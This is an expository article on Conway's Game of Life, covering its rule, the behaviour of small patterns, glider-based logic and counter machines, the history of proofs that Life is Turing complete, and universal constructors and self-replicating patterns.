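# Conway's Game of Life and whether simple rules can produce arbitrarily complex behaviour

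## The rules of Life and why Conway chose them

Conway's Game of Life, usually just called Life, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change together according to a rule that depends only on nearby cells. The mathematician John Horton Conway developed it at Cambridge with a group of graduate students, and it became public in October 1970. The player chooses only which cells start out live, and the rule determines everything after that. The rule fits in two sentences, yet a suitable starting arrangement can carry out any computation that a computer can. Life has therefore become the standard example of complicated behaviour from simple rules, and people now cite it in arguments outside recreational mathematics, such as whether an AI system with a simple goal would behave in simple ways. How well the example supports such arguments depends on what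 the rule does and how Conway arrived at it.

### The rule

The grid is an endless sheet of square cells. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, four that share a side with it and four that touch it at a corner. Its state in the next generation depends on its current state and how many of its neighbours are live. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and a live cell with two or three stays live. Every other cell is dead in the next generation. Enthusiasts write this rule as B3/S23, where B stands for birth, S for survival, and each digit for a number of live neighbours that causes it.

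All cells change at once, so each cell's live neighbours are counted in the old generation. Gardner's (1970) *Scientific American* column, *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, which introduced Life to the public, explains how to do this by hand with counters on a board. The player puts a second black counter on each live cell that is about to die and a white counter on each empty cell where a birth is due. After checking the position, the player removes the counters from the dying cells and replaces the white counters with black ones.

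In a row of three live cells, the two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so both become live. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the result is a column of three. By the same count, the column turns back into the row one generation later. Conway called this pattern the blinker. The update has to be simultaneous, because if a player removed the left-hand cell of the row first and then recounted, the two remaining cells would have one live neighbour each, and the next step would empty the board.

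The glider has five live cells and takes four generations to come back to its own shape.

| Generation | Live cells (column, row) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) |
| 1 | (1,2) (3,2) (2,3) (3,3) (2,4) |
| 2 | (3,2) (1,3) (3,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 4 | (3,2) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4) |

In the first step, (2,1) and (1,3) die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cells (1,2) and (2,4) each have exactly three live neighbours and become live, and the other three live cells survive. At generation 2 the shape is a mirror image of the original, flipped about a diagonal and shifted down by one row. By generation 4 a second flip has undone the first, and the original shape appears one column to the right and one row down, although the cells themselves have only switched on and off.

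A cell's next state depends only on itself and the cells adjacent to it, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per generation, a limit Conway called the speed of light. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, a quarter of that speed, and Conway proved that nothing travels diagonally faster.

### What small patterns do

Some patterns never change. In a two-by-two block, every live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block stays the same. Players call such patterns still lifes, and other common ones include the beehive, loaf, boat and ship. Oscillators return to their starting state after a fixed number of generations, called the period. The blinker has period 2, and players found larger oscillators with periods of 3, 8 and 15 early on. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) sets out a proof, completed in July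 2023, that Life has oscillators of every period. Spaceships, such as the glider, are patterns that reappear in a different place. Conway knew of four spaceships in 1970.

It is hard to guess which of these outcomes a small pattern will have. Conway followed straight rows of up to twenty live cells, and the results that Gardner printed show no visible trend. Five cells become four blinkers, six vanish, seven become four beehives, ten become an oscillator of period 15, fourteen and fifteen vanish, and twenty leave two blocks. A small change to a pattern can also greatly change its outcome. Seven cells in the shape of an H are gone by the sixth generation, but if the middle cell moves up by one to make an arch, the pattern runs for 173 generations and leaves five blinkers and eight still lifes.

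The most famous case is the R-pentomino, which has only five cells, at (2,1), (3,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,3), and looks a little like a lower-case r. Alcover (2016), in *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, tabulated its population in each generation, starting with 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18 and 11. When Gardner's column went to press, Conway had followed the pattern for 460 generations, with some help from a computer, and could not say how it would end. He noted "a lot of miscellaneous junk stagnating around" and a few small regions that were still active.

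According to Gardner's later book chapter *The Game of Life, Part I*, Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University were the first to find out what happens to the R-pentomino, which settles at generation 1,103. The *R-pentomino* page of LifeWiki, the enthusiasts' encyclopedia of Life, lists what is left: eight blocks, six gliders, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf and a ship, 116 live cells in all. The pattern counts as settled even though the gliders keep moving, because they will never hit anything. Every other shape made of five or fewer cells joined along their sides settles within ten generations.

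Gardner used the name methuselah for a pattern of fewer than ten cells that takes more than fifty generations to settle. The acorn, a seven-cell pattern found by Charles Corderman, takes 5,206 generations to settle, longer than the R-pentomino.

### Where the rule came from

Cellular automata grew out of the mathematician John von Neumann's attempt in the 1950s to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. He first imagined a machine roaming a warehouse of spare parts, but his friend Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the warehouse with a grid. Each cell in von Neumann's grid had 29 possible states and responded to the four cells beside it. He proved that this grid has a pattern of about 200,000 cells that reproduces itself. According to Gardner's outline, the pattern contains a general-purpose computer and can extend an arm into empty space to build whatever a blueprint describes.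 It copies itself by following a blueprint of itself.

Conway thought the 29 states were a result of how von Neumann had built his system. According to Conway's account in *Games, Life and the Game of Life* (Thomas, 2002), von Neumann added a few more states whenever he wanted a new ability, such as sending messages. Conway expected a sufficiently complicated system to have general computing power without anyone designing it in. He compared such a system to a warehouse full of electronic parts wired together at random. Somebody who lived with it for long enough would learn what the buttons did and could eventually make it add. The practical task was then to find a very simple system that people could watch for long enough to learn how to program it.

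That last condition largely determined the choice of rule. The group tried out candidates over coffee on a Go board of 19 by 19 points, for about eighteen months by Conway's recollection. Patterns exploded if births were slightly too easy, and almost everything died if deaths were. A pattern whose radius grows by one cell per generation is off the board after nine or ten generations. *The Sexual Side of Life* (Conway and Khovanova, 2010) explains why a birth needs three live neighbours. If two were enough, two live cells side by side at the edge of a population, with nothing beyond them, would bring the two empty cells in front of them to life, because each of those cells touches both live ones. The new pair would do the same to the next two empty cells, so the edge would advance by one cell per generation for ever.

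For a while the group used three states instead of two: empty, and two kinds of live cell that they thought of as sexes, with rules for which parents could produce which offspring. After several rounds of adjustment, a cell's sex affected only the sex of its children, so they dropped the distinction and were left with the rule of Life.

Conway selected Life from 262,144 possible rules of its type. Each rule determines whether a cell will be alive in the next generation, based on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are, which gives 18 cases and 2^18 rules. Kee and McCrum (2026), in *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature*, ran Life and 1,000 of the other rules from ten random starts each and timed how long the grid took to empty or fall into a cycle. Life lasted far longer on average than any of the others. The size of the gap is somewhat suspect, because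 a rule that keeps a large board in constant disorder should also take a very long time to repeat itself, and the study covered well under one per cent of the rules. Lasting a long time also doesn't show that a rule can compute anything. Conway told Schleicher (2013), in *Interview with John Horton Conway*, that he guessed systems able to compute anything are "all over the place", but that few people would spend a year of coffee breaks learning to understand one.

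### The question about growth

Gardner's 1970 account lists three aims, none of which mentions computers. Conway wanted a rule under which no starting pattern has a simple proof that it grows without limit, some patterns apparently do grow without limit, and some simple patterns change for a considerable time before they vanish, freeze or start to oscillate. The argument about two live neighbours is the kind of simple proof that the first aim excludes. Gardner wrote that the purpose was to make the behaviour of the population "unpredictable".

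Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of the year. The column suggested that a "gun" that keeps shooting out gliders, or a moving pattern that leaves a trail behind it, might disprove the conjecture.

In November 1970 Bill Gosper, one of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a glider gun. According to LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun*, it has 36 live cells in a box 36 cells wide and 9 high, and it was the first finite pattern known to grow without bound. Every 30 generations it returns to its starting state, having released another glider, which adds five live cells to the grid. Its main working part is the queen bee, a small pattern that shuttles back and forth. The queen bee also appears in the history of the R-pentomino, between generations 774 and 791, where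 the MIT group had glimpsed it without being sure what they had seen.

Decades later, Conway told Thomas that when he offered the prize, his group already had nearly all the parts for a computer made of gliders and lacked only a steady source of them, so "I sort of advertised for it". This is a little hard to reconcile with the printed conjecture that no such thing exists, and Conway admitted to Schleicher that he tended to remember his own role as better than the letters of the time showed. Still, the column mentioned a glider gun before anybody had seen one, which suggests that he had the idea in mind. Within two weeks of the gun's discovery, both groups had shown that gliders, used as signals, let Life carry out any computation.

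### What "any computation" means

The standard definition of a computation goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described what he called automatic machines. Alonzo Church first called them Turing machines in a review the next year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, as long as it needs to be, and a head that is over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and it follows a finite table of instructions. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, the table either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move one square (left or right) and the next state, or makes the machine stop.

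A machine that adds one to a binary number is among the smallest useful Turing machines. It starts on the rightmost digit. If the head reads 1, the machine writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it changes two 1s to 0s and then a 0 to 1, which leaves 1100, or twelve. Machines with longer tables of rules can do more complicated tasks. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and does whatever that machine would do. No other realistic model of general computation proposed so far has turned out to be more powerful. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that none ever will. Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* explains that it is a thesis rather than a theorem because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic".

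A system is Turing complete, or universal, if it can compute everything that Turing machines can. For Life, this means that for any Turing machine and any input, there is a starting pattern whose later generations reproduce the machine's computation in a form that lets an observer read the result. The definition assumes unlimited space and time and sets no minimum speed. Gardner remarked that Life could calculate pi to any number of digits, but very inefficiently.

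Turing completeness concerns what the rule permits. It guarantees that certain starting patterns exist, but somebody has to place every cell in them. What the rule usually produces from starts that nobody has arranged is a separate question, and the answer could be dull even if the grid can support computers. Nearly all the smallest patterns die out or stop changing within ten generations. Whether anyone can predict a pattern's future is a third question, which the other two don't settle. The R-pentomino is a small, unremarkable shape that ends in unremarkable debris, yet in October 1970 nobody could say what would become of it. Gosper's gun is rare, and its discovery took the offer of a prize, but its future on an otherwise empty grid is easy to describe because it adds five live cells every 30 generations, without end.

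## How a computer is built inside Life

Life is Turing complete even if the starting pattern has to be finite. For every Turing machine and input, some finite pattern will carry out the computation. *Game of Life*, a page on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, states the theorem as the existence of a universal computer with finitely many live cells and credits it to Conway in 1982. The proof constructs such a computer by combining wires, logic gates and memory made from gliders and still lifes.

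"Carry out" needs a definition, and Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life*, complained that none of the earlier writers they had read gave one. They showed how a careless definition fails, using a trivial cellular automaton in which every cell copies the cell beside it, so that the whole configuration slides along. If people may start it from any infinite configuration, they can choose a row in which the cell at position k is live exactly when a universal Turing machine stops on the given input after k steps. The automaton would then count as universal for moving the answer past an observer, although all the computing was done in choosing the starting row.

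Durand and Róka therefore restricted how the grid may be set up and read. A program must be able to write out the starting configuration from the input, and that configuration must be periodic outside a finite region, as an empty grid is. A program must also be able to determine from a later generation whether the computation has finished and what the answer is. The theorem about finite patterns is stricter still, because it requires every cell outside the starting pattern to be dead at the start.

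### Gliders as signals

A glider serves as a pulse, and the diagonal line it travels along serves as a wire. In each regular time slot, a glider counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Gosper's gun, which emits a glider every 30 generations, is the clock. An eater, a small still life, destroys a glider that runs into it and then recovers its shape, so designers put eaters wherever unwanted gliders would otherwise escape.

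Two colliding gliders can produce many different results, depending on their positions and timing. The most useful result for logic is that both vanish, and the fastest such collision leaves the grid empty after four generations. Carlini, who described his Life circuits in a series of blog posts, instead uses a collision that leaves a block. The next glider from the gun hits the block and both disappear, which clears the crossing.

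A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. It consists of a gun firing across the path of the input, A. If a glider arrives on A, it and the gun's glider destroy each other and nothing comes out. If no glider arrives, the gun's glider flies on and becomes the output.

AND and OR gates both start with a gun whose stream crosses the path of input A and then that of input B.

| A | B | What happens to the gun's glider | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B |
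|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | It crosses both paths and survives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | It and the glider on B destroy each other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | It and the glider on A destroy each other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | It and the glider on A destroy each other, and the glider on B flies on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output of the AND gate is any glider that continues along B's path. A glider on A removes the gun's glider, so a glider on B can pass. Otherwise, the gun's glider destroys any glider on B. The OR gate uses the gun's own glider, which survives only if both inputs are 0. Sending that signal through a NOT gate produces a glider whenever at least one input is 1. Eaters absorb any leftover gliders.

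### Wiring the gates together

Connecting gates is harder than making them. Two wires often have to cross, but gliders from an ordinary gun are so close together that two full streams can't pass through each other. Conway's solution uses the kickback, a collision that destroys one glider and sends the other back the way it came. A single glider shuttles between two parallel streams, and at each end it destroys a few gliders and bounces back, leaving regular gaps. A third stream fired across the other two keeps only the gliders that arrive at a gap. Streams thinned this way can cross if they are timed correctly.

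Turning a signal round a corner is also a problem. The outputs of AND and OR gates travel in the same direction as their inputs, but a NOT gate's output is a glider from the gun and leaves at right angles to the input. Any chain of NOT gates that turns a signal round one corner therefore also inverts it.

Conway solved this by using only one of every ten places in a stream for the signal. The next place always holds an extra glider, the follower, and the stream runs into a full stream from another gun. If the signal is 1, its glider and the first three gliders of the full stream destroy one another, and the follower passes through the gap. If the signal is 0, the follower hits the second glider of the full stream and disappears along with the second, third and fourth. The follower survives exactly when the signal is 1, so it is a copy of the signal travelling in the same direction. The gap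 in the full stream also depends on the signal, and further collisions can turn it into another copy or an inverted one.

The inputs to a gate must also arrive at the same moment, so designers lengthen the shorter path with extra bends. With ways to cross, copy and delay signals, they can build any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates in Life. *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014) describes an adder that David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built in the mid-1980s. Two binary numbers enter as streams, lowest digit first, one digit every 60 generations. If a pair of digits produces a carry, a glider loops back to join the next pair, so the adder can handle numbers of any length.

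### Storing a number as a distance

The adder can handle numbers of any length because it has to store only the carry. Most computations have to store much more and, unlike a Turing machine's tape, a circuit of fixed size can't store an unlimited amount. Gliders circulating in a loop can hold information, but a loop with room for n gliders has only 2^n possible contents. Without outside input, a machine built entirely from such loops must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever.

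Conway's argument appeared in *Winning Ways for your Mathematical Plays* (1982), which he wrote with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy. Once there are gates and wires, according to a passage quoted in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022), it is "just an engineering problem to construct an arbitrarily large finite (and very slow!) computer". Universality requires more, because a single finite pattern must be able to carry out computations whose storage needs aren't known in advance.

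Conway stored a number as the distance of a block from a fixed starting point. The block always has four live cells, but it can represent a number of any size because the empty grid gives it unlimited room to move. Two gliders arriving in the right formation pull the block three cells closer along a diagonal, and a group of thirty pushes it three cells further away. Each three-cell shift changes the number by one. Conway also showed how to detect when the block is back at its starting point, which represents zero.

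In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a much more efficient working version. It moves the block one cell at a time, using two gliders to pull it and three to push it, and can do this every 120 generations.

### Why two counters are enough

A counter is a stored number that a machine can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. A counter machine has a few counters and a finite list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds one to a counter and specifies the next instruction. Another checks whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine jumps to one instruction. If not, the machine subtracts one from the counter and jumps to a different instruction. A third kind stops the machine.

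Adding two counters takes three instructions. The first subtracts one from counter c, or jumps to the third if c is already zero. The second adds one to counter d and returns to the first. The third stops the machine. If c starts at 2 and d at 3, the machine stops with c at 0 and d at 5.

Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that such a machine can imitate any Turing machine. The proof only needs to cover Turing machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, because the symbols of a larger alphabet can be coded as groups of 0s and 1s. The tape on each side of the head can then be read as a binary number, with the lowest digit next to the head.

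Suppose the binary digits to the left are 101, the head is over a 1, and the digits to the right are 01. The left side is 5, and the right side is 2 because its lowest digit comes first. If the machine writes 0 and moves left, the right-hand number doubles and the 0 is added to it, which makes 4. The left-hand number halves to 2, and the remainder, 1, is the digit now under the head. A counter machine can do all of this. To double a number, it repeatedly subtracts one from the counter holding it and adds two to a second counter, which starts at zero, until the first counter reaches zero.

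Kun sketches the argument in a blog post on Life. Each side of the tape needs one counter for its number and another for working space, for a total of four counters. The last step reduces these to two by packing several numbers into one. Two numbers a and b can be packed as 2^a × 3^b. If a is 3 and b is 2, the packed number is 8 × 9 = 72. No other pair gives 72, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

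| Step on a or b | Step on the packed number | Starting from 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Add one to a | Multiply by 2 | 144 |
| Subtract one from a | Divide by 2 | 36 |
| Add one to b | Multiply by 3 | 216 |
| Subtract one from b | Divide by 3 | 24 |
| Test whether b is zero | See whether dividing by 3 leaves a remainder | No remainder, so b is not zero |

The program uses the second counter as working space for these steps. To divide by 3, it repeatedly takes three from the first counter and adds one to the second, so counters holding 72 and 0 end up holding 0 and 24. If the first counter runs out partway through a group of three, the number was not a multiple of 3, so b was zero, and the program restores the original number. One counter can hold four numbers in the same way, as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c × 7^d.

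Two blocks and a finite circuit are therefore enough to simulate any Turing machine. The circuit contains the list of instructions and sends out the groups of gliders. The starting positions of the blocks represent the input.

This makes the machine extremely slow. Ten 1s in a row beside the head make the number 1,023, which is packed as a power of 2 to give 2^1023, a number with 308 digits. The block would have to sit at least that many cells away, and the machine would have to move it there one unit at a time.

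### Machines that people have built

Conway's proof describes parts and how to combine them, but he didn't draw a complete machine. Paul Rendell finished the first explicit Turing machine in Life in April 2000. It has three states and three symbols, and its program doubles a string of 1s.

The machine's table of instructions is a square of nine memory cells, one for each combination of state and symbol. To look up an instruction, the machine sends one spaceship along a row and another up a column. They collide beside the chosen cell, and the cell releases a train of gliders that encodes the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. The tape consists of two stacks, one on each side of the machine. Each place in a stack holds a symbol as a group of gliders trapped between two streams, which bounce them back and forth through kickback collisions. To move the head relative to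 the tape, the machine shifts the tape by adding a symbol to one stack and removing one from the other.

Each step takes 11,040 generations, and turning 11 into 1111 takes 15 steps. The tape has a fixed length, so this pattern alone is not a universal computer, however large its table of instructions.

Paul Chapman's machine of 2002 follows Conway's plan more closely. It has twelve counters, each based on Hickerson's sliding block, above rows of circuitry for 87 instructions. A spaceship travelling along a row starts that row's instruction. A splitter then makes a second spaceship, so that one can change a counter while the other goes back to select the next row. The 87 instructions form a program that can imitate any other counter machine, given a description of it. Five of the counters hold this description as products of powers of primes. The machine takes 1,560 instruction cycles to compute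 1 + 1.

In 2010 Rendell expanded his own machine to 13 states and eight symbols, enough for a universal Turing machine. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes how he then made the pattern extend its tape, which had been fixed in length. Two convoys of spaceships travel outwards beside each stack, dropping gliders that collide to build new, empty places at its end. They add places faster than the machine can use them, so no computation can run off the end of the tape, even though the starting pattern is finite.

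Rendell's thesis gives these sizes and running times:

| Machine | Live cells at the start | Area in cells | Task | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendell's Turing machine | 36,500 | 1,700 × 1,600 | Double a string of two 1s | 165,600 |
| Chapman's counter machine | 240,000 | 3,800 × 18,860 | 1 + 1 | 32.5 million |
| Rendell's universal machine with a growing tape | 692,000 | 100,000 × 100,000 | Double a string of three symbols | 141 million |

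When the last of these finishes, its convoys have spread it over a square 141 million cells wide, and it has 971 million live cells. Rendell's laptop nevertheless ran the whole computation in 69 seconds using Hashlife, an algorithm Gosper published in 1984 that saves time by reusing its results whenever the same arrangement of cells recurs.

More recent designs look more like ordinary computers. Nicolas Loizeau built an eight-bit programmable one in 2016. His page *Building a computer in Conway's game of life* says he wanted to illustrate Turing completeness with something more impressive and easier to program than a basic Turing machine. The computer uses only four basic parts: a gun that fires every 60 generations, a reflector that turns gliders through a right angle, a duplicator and an eater. Hackaday's *A Computer In The Game Of Life* (2020) reports that it has 64 bytes of memory, and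 that Loizeau wrote Python scripts to assemble the pattern because it was too big to place by hand. Its memory is fixed, so it falls short of the theorem, as Rendell's first machine did. In 2021 Loizeau announced a scalable version. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, an enthusiast known as "blah" released a 32-bit processor with 15 registers in December 2024, designed to run well under Hashlife.

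### When was the theorem proved?

The groups in Cambridge and at MIT are both supposed to have had a proof in 1970, but as far as Durand and Róka knew in 1998, Gosper had never published the MIT proof. The usual reference is therefore the 1982 account in *Winning Ways*, which Durand and Róka thought contained a mistake.

Their objection is that the guns keep firing while a signal travels through a circuit, so the circuit also puts out meaningless signals at other moments. An observer can ignore these in a circuit that only does logic, but in a counter machine they can push or pull a block and corrupt a stored number. Slower guns could prevent this by letting each signal clear the circuit before the next one enters. But the slow guns in Conway's construction grow in proportion to the time between their gliders. Larger guns make the circuit longer, and a longer circuit needs even slower guns.

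Durand and Róka hedged this criticism with "as far as we understood it", and they saw several possible solutions. One was to find guns that grow more slowly than their period, which they had heard existed but couldn't find a reference for. Another was to build only one small universal machine, which would need only a single suitable gun. They admitted that this was not a formal proof.

They also proved that Life can imitate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton. Each cell of the other automaton becomes a large square in Life, with a circuit inside that computes the cell's next state and wires that carry the result to the neighbouring squares. The wires have different lengths, so some signals need delaying. If there isn't enough room for the delays, the layout can be enlarged. Making it M times as wide makes the necessary delays M times as long but provides M^2 times as much room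 for them, so a large enough square always has enough room. Some of these automata are universal, so Life must be universal too. Even an empty cell of the other automaton needs a square full of working circuits, so the starting pattern has infinitely many live cells. Their definition of universality permits this because the pattern repeats periodically, but this construction doesn't prove the theorem about finite patterns.

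Stephen Wolfram raised a broader objection in 2002. Wolfram Science's *[Universality in] 2D cellular automata*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, says that Conway apparently never completed his explicit proof, and that people often took the existence of logic gates to imply universality. The Turing machines built in Life by then all had fixed tapes, which are not enough for universality. Wolfram warned that extending such constructions is tricky because structures and signals can occasionally fail to match in ways that are easy to miss. He concluded that nobody had yet given a complete and rigorous proof, though he had "no doubt at all" that Life was universal.

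The warning about timing was reasonable. Chapman later rebuilt his counter machine from still lifes that gliders activate, and in that version a glider preparing one instruction could overtake the signal that had started the previous one. The signal then triggered both instructions, so two instruction cycles ran at once and soon led to more. Chapman fixed this by inserting an instruction that does nothing, which shortened the distance the glider had to travel.

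Chapman's first counter machine, announced later in 2002, answered the objection about fixed tapes because it represents a number by the distance to a block, which can move as far away as the number requires. LifeWiki calls the machine a finite universal computer. Rendell's growing tape answered the same objection differently, and his book *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (2016), based on his thesis, presents the result as a proof. Rendell didn't dispute that a counter machine is universal, but he wanted a proof that more people could follow, with a tape that anybody can read directly. The input and output of Chapman's machine are products of prime powers, which have to be decoded.

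Rendell's proof consists of a complete pattern, an explanation of every part and successful runs on examples. It is not a formal proof that a computer can check line by line. The runs alone can't show that the machine works for every program and forever. The explanation is needed to show that, mainly because it establishes that the parts repeat in fixed cycles and meet only in a limited number of ways. Mathematicians normally argue about constructions this way. Unlike the account in *Winning Ways*, Rendell's proof comes with a pattern that any reader can download and run.

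Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, built a version of Life inside Life out of logic circuits and verified it with HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their proof accounts for the time signals need to travel, which is where Wolfram expected hidden mistakes. But their circuit is infinite, like the one in Durand and Róka's proof, so it doesn't replace the finite machines of Chapman and Rendell.

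The date of the proof therefore depends on what a reader accepts as proof. The main ideas were in print by 1982, and a finite universal pattern that people could run existed by the end of 2002. Wolfram's complaint was fair when he made it, but it is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem.

### Speed, damage and ordinary starting patterns

A universal machine can be very slow, so even a small calculation can take a huge number of generations. Rendell tested the fixed-tape version of his universal machine by having it imitate a Turing machine that multiplies. The multiplying machine needs 443 steps to multiply four by four. The universal machine takes 57,108 steps to imitate them, and each of those takes 18,960 generations, for a total of about 1.08 billion. Running them with Hashlife took 21 minutes on Rendell's laptop.

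How slowly a computer runs in Life depends heavily on its design. The running time of Chapman's machine grows exponentially, and it becomes impractical for programs of more than three or four instructions. The running time of Rendell's universal machine grows almost in proportion to the number of steps it simulates, provided that its instructions are in a good order. The register machine in Carlini's *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life* finds the factors of 15 in a few minutes. Kun guessed that any useful computation would probably take longer in Life than the Sun will last, which is plausible for a machine with two counters but too pessimistic for the better designs.

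The theorem also doesn't show that a computer in Life can survive damage. It concerns a pattern on an otherwise empty grid, where nothing arrives from outside. A stray glider on a signal path would count as a 1, and one that struck a block used to store a number could remove the block and so erase the number. Carlini's gates use gliders to remove blocks on purpose. A proof of universality doesn't have to include any way of detecting or repairing such errors, and even the correct signals have to arrive at exactly the right time.

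Kun points out that an infinite grid filled at random would contain every finite pattern, including all these computers, with probability 1. This follows from the grid's infinite size and would be true under any rule, even one that erased everything in the next generation.

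## What Life can and cannot construct

Turing completeness doesn't settle what Life can build. A computer in Life gives its answer in a code, such as a stream of gliders or the distance to a block. It could work out the state of every cell in another pattern without being able to put those cells on the grid. To construct the pattern, it would have to make the right cells live in the right places.

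### Building with gliders

Enthusiasts build patterns in Life by making gliders collide. biggieblog's *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* compares construction methods the way computer scientists compare computers, treating two methods as equally powerful if they can build the same things, however slowly. The standard is construction by a set of gliders that arrive from far away on an otherwise empty grid.

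Two gliders can collide in 71 different ways, according to LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis*. Of these collisions, 28 leave nothing, six leave a block, and others leave a single boat, loaf, beehive or eater. One collision takes 530 generations to settle and leaves four gliders and some small objects. Larger objects usually have to be built in several stages, in which early gliders make temporary still lifes at chosen spots and later gliders hit these and turn them into the finished object. Building Gosper's gun takes eight gliders. In December 2025 enthusiasts completed a set of glider recipes for every still life with up to 23 cells, of which 1,646,147 have exactly 23.

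Many recipes need gliders from several directions at exactly the right moments. A machine can more easily send gliders from one side, one at a time, letting everything settle before the next one arrives. Such a sequence, called a slow salvo, can build anything the original recipes can, because it can set out a group of still lifes so that one last glider starts a chain reaction, which releases all the gliders of the original recipe at the right places and times.

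### Machines that build from a description

A universal constructor in Life is a pattern that can build anything gliders can build, given suitable instructions. It first reads a description of the target; this description may be a train of gliders. Each instruction sends gliders along fixed lines towards a small object called the elbow, often a block. LifeWiki's *Universal constructor* lists three operations the machine needs: pulling the elbow closer, pushing it away, and making a new glider leave at right angles. Moving the elbow before firing sets the line each new glider will follow, so the machine can send a slow salvo to the building site. The salvo places the parts one after another, and its last glider starts the new pattern.

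The machine can't reproduce itself just by following its own description, because the second machine would have no description and could build nothing. Including a description of the description doesn't help, because that would need describing too, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this by using the description twice, so that it only has to describe the machine. The machine first follows the description as instructions for building the new machine. It then copies the description symbol by symbol, without acting on it, and attaches the copy to the new machine.

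According to *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* (2025), von Neumann required the offspring of a self-reproducing pattern to contain a universal computer. Without such a condition, self-reproduction can be trivial. For example, under B1357/S1357, a rule of the same type as Life, every pattern copies itself.

*Winning Ways* outlined Conway's proof that Life has a universal constructor, but again gave no complete pattern. Conway's method of aiming gliders relied on kickback collisions, and later builders found much simpler ones. In 2004 Paul Chapman made a working prototype and programmed it to build a single eater. Dave Greene's blog *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* explains that the prototype could in theory have built another machine like itself, but it had no way of copying its tape.

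Andrew Wade's Gemini, announced in May 2010, was the first spaceship that moves by building a new copy of itself and deleting the old one. LifeWiki's *Gemini* gives its size as 846,278 live cells in a box about 4.2 million cells on each side. It has two identical halves, each with three construction arms. A tape of gliders shuttles between the halves and makes each one build its replacement and destroy its predecessor. Gemini moves 5,120 cells in one direction and 1,024 in the other in 33,699,586 generations. Wade avoided having to copy the tape by passing the same gliders on to the new halves, so Gemini moves without multiplying.

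Greene solved that problem in November 2013 with a pattern that copies its tape as well. It has 290,096 live cells in a box about 14.8 million cells wide, and one cycle takes 237,228,617 generations. LifeWiki's *Linear propagator* calls it "arguably" the first replicator in Life, because the number of copies grows steadily instead of doubling, and definitions differ on whether that counts. By either definition, it does in Life what von Neumann had needed 29 cell states to achieve.

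### Life inside Life

Life can also simulate itself on a larger scale, because Durand and Róka's result about simulating other cellular automata applies to Life itself. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) gives the exact statement. Each simulated cell is a K-by-K block of Life cells, and running Life for T generations turns the blocks into those for the next simulated generation. When Life simulates itself, each block acts as one giant Life cell, or metacell.

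Brice Due's OTCA metapixel is a metacell of this kind, but it works only if its neighbours already exist. Even a dead cell needs a full set of machinery, as in Durand and Róka's construction.

Adam Goucher removed this requirement in 2018 with the 0E0P metacell, which contains a universal constructor and represents a dead cell as empty space. When a simulated cell is born, construction arms build a metacell there, and when it dies, the metacell destroys itself. *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post on Goucher's blog cp4space, describes how one metacell builds four copies of itself and then disappears. The number of metacells rises to thirteen, then all but one destroy themselves, leaving an exact copy of the original. A finite pattern in the simulated Life is therefore also a finite pattern in the real one.

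### Fifteen gliders are enough

Gliders can build a universal constructor, which can build anything that gliders can. It might therefore be possible to start every such construction with the same small number of gliders. Because there are infinitely many patterns to build and a fixed number of gliders can differ only in where they start, the instructions must be encoded in the distances between the gliders, and those distances can have no upper limit.

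In 2018 Goucher and Greene found a way to read instructions from a distance. An object approaches a fixed point along a diagonal at a twelfth of a cell per generation, while gliders bounce between the two at a quarter of a cell per generation. If the object is D cells away when a glider sets out, the glider and the object close the gap at a third of a cell per generation and meet after 3D generations. The glider takes another 3D generations to return. The object moves D/2 cells closer in those 6D generations, so each round trip halves the distance.

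Each halving leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, which is one binary digit of the original distance. A distance of 13 units, for example, halves to 6 with remainder 1, then to 3 with remainder 0, then to 1 with remainder 1, and the final 1 is the last digit. The digits 1, 0, 1, 1 are the binary number 1101 read backwards. The machine uses such digits as commands for a construction arm.

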